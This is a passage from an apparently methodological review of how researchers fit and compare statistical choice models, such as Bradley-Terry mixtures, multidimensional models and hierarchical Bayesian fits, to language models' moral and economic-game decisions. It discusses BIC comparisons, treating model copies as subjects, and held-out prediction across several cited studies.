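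Collecting several choices in one call would help researchers infer the rankings. In the study, each comparison is a separate call, so the component behind one choice has no connection to the component behind the next, and the researchers have only the table of choice probabilities to work from. If a language model instead made ten choices after a single chain of thought, a real component should affect all ten. For example, a model that protected the child in one dilemma would be more likely to protect the pregnant woman in another. The researchers would need to vary the order of the questions, because earlier answers can also influence later ones.

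Another check is to change the conditions and see whether the components respond as expected. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) do this in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, which studies how nine language models estimate lengths and distances. They blur the images or give the model more context, then test whether the fitted weight on prior expectations rises, because they don't treat a good fit to a Bayesian model as sufficient evidence that a language model behaves in a Bayesian way. Similarly, if one moral component represents concern for vulnerable people, a prompt that emphasises vulnerability should make that component more likely while leaving the ranking within each component roughly unchanged.

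### Mixtures and multidimensional comparisons

A Bradley-Terry component is a probability distribution over rankings, and a coin toss is equivalent to drawing a ranking at random. A mixture Bradley-Terry model with any number of components is therefore a special case of the general random utility model. It couldn't exactly fit any of the 47 sets of choices that failed the mixture test of Wasson and colleagues, though it might come close. It makes sense to run the general test before trying to count components.

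Chawla and colleagues mention another possible source of cycles, which is that a language model compares options on several dimensions at once. They didn't fit a model of this kind. A simple multidimensional Bradley-Terry model gives each option a utility u and two further coordinates, a and b:

ln(P(i, j) / P(j, i)) = uᵢ − uⱼ + (aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ)

If the last term is zero for every pair, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Otherwise, an option's advantage depends on which option it is compared with, and this can create cycles. Suppose three options have equal utilities and coordinates (1.41, 0), (−0.71, 1.22) and (−0.71, −1.22). The last term is then 1.73 for each step around the cycle, so the first option beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each 85% of the time.

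If a model's choices come from a mixture of rankings, the triangle inequality limits the average probability around a cycle of three options (A over B, B over C, C over A) to 67%. An average above that limit by more than noise would explain rules out mixtures and favours a multidimensional comparison or some other rule that depends on the pair.

For weaker cycles, both the mixture and the multidimensional model may fit, so the researcher has to compare their predictions for held-out pairs. The two models have different implications for the number of moral dimensions. A mixture means that the language model ranks by different standards on different occasions, whereas a multidimensional model means that several considerations affect the same comparison and could produce the same cycle every time. A researcher who compares only a single ranking with a mixture can't distinguish between these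 explanations.

### Comparisons of other choice models

Other studies compare models of how language models choose in economic games. These games involve payoffs to other people, but not moral dilemmas of the kind discussed so far.

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired up 800 agents. Each agent was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B with one of three personas that differed in their attitude to risk. Each agent chose one of nine places to forage, where places with higher rewards also had a higher risk of attack. Partners shared the same outcome, which was determined by the midpoint of their two choices. The researchers used BIC to compare three models of each agent's choices: one that ignored the partner, one in which having a partner changed the agent's attitude to risk, and one that gave weight to the partner's preference.

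The last of these, the other-regarding model, was best for 53% of agents and 68% of people. On average, its BIC for the agents was 18.6 lower than that of the model with a changed attitude to risk. Both models have four parameters, so the penalty cancels out and the comparison is between their likelihoods.

The social weight in the other-regarding model measures how far an agent moves towards the place it expects its partner to choose, not its concern for the partner's payoff. An agent with a negative weight moves away from that place, and the other-regarding model can still fit it best. The weight was zero or less for 42% of agents, compared with 22% of people. A better fit with a second weight therefore doesn't show that the agent has a second value.

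Small technical choices can also change the result. Okada and colleagues found that the published likelihoods for people used two formats. Recomputing them in one format lowered the share of people best described by the other-regarding model from 90% to 68%.

The result also depends on which models are compared. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) uses BIC to compare many formulas for how someone might value their own and others' payoffs. On average, raising payoffs to a power worsened BIC by about 565 across all the formulas, but improved it by about 225 when three kinds of formula, including those based on payoff ratios, were excluded. Readers therefore need to know which models were averaged to judge whether a feature matters.

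### Copies of one model as separate subjects

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models anticipate an opponent's moves. In one game, an agent played an employee who chose in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while a computer program chose whether to inspect. Each group had 49 to 100 agents, all running the same language model with the same prompt. The researchers fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates each agent's parameters and how much those parameters vary between agents.

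The variance between agents was close to zero in every group of language models, but not among people, as one would expect because copies of one model have no lasting differences to estimate. The vague priors used for people gave unstable estimates for the language models, so Sohail and colleagues used a more informative prior for the group average.

Treating copies of a language model as separate subjects can make a conclusion look more certain than it is. In a second game, based on rock-paper-scissors, the researchers estimated which strategy was most common in each group. For GPT-5, one strategy model had an estimated probability of 1.00 of being the most common. But a more complex model fitted GPT-5's choices equally well before the penalty for its two extra parameters. The simpler model had only a modest advantage for each subject, but adding up that advantage across 188 nearly identical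 subjects made the result look almost certain.

Sohail and colleagues also checked whether the best model in each group could reproduce the observed behaviour, which many comparisons omit. For DeepSeek without a special prompt, the best model by leave-one-out was simple reinforcement learning, clearly ahead of a model that doesn't learn. Agents simulated from it worked in 66% of rounds, while the real DeepSeek agents worked in 1.4%. The model could predict DeepSeek's next choice from the previous ones, but it didn't generate anything like DeepSeek's behaviour when it had to run on its own choices.

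A researcher who compares one moral ranking with several should likewise simulate complete sets of choices from the winning model. If the simulated choices contain far fewer or much weaker cycles than the real choices, even the winning model is inadequate.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) use a more demanding form of held-out prediction. They gave language models 24 personas with different priorities and had them play three games about shared resources. Their choice model has weights for the agent's own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment. It also allows for errors such as short-sighted planning, repeating the previous action and occasional random choices, because otherwise poor planning could look like selfishness.

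Estimating the preferences and the errors together improved predictions in held-out situations. Models fitted to one game also had some success predicting choices in the others, whereas preferences estimated from standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict them. Because a new game changes the incentives, predicting choices across games is better evidence for stable weights than predicting more rounds of the same game. Some of the success may still come from habits that carry over, such as repeating the last action. For moral dilemmas, the equivalent would be to estimate one ranking or several from trolley cases, then predict whom the same language model would choose to receive a kidney.
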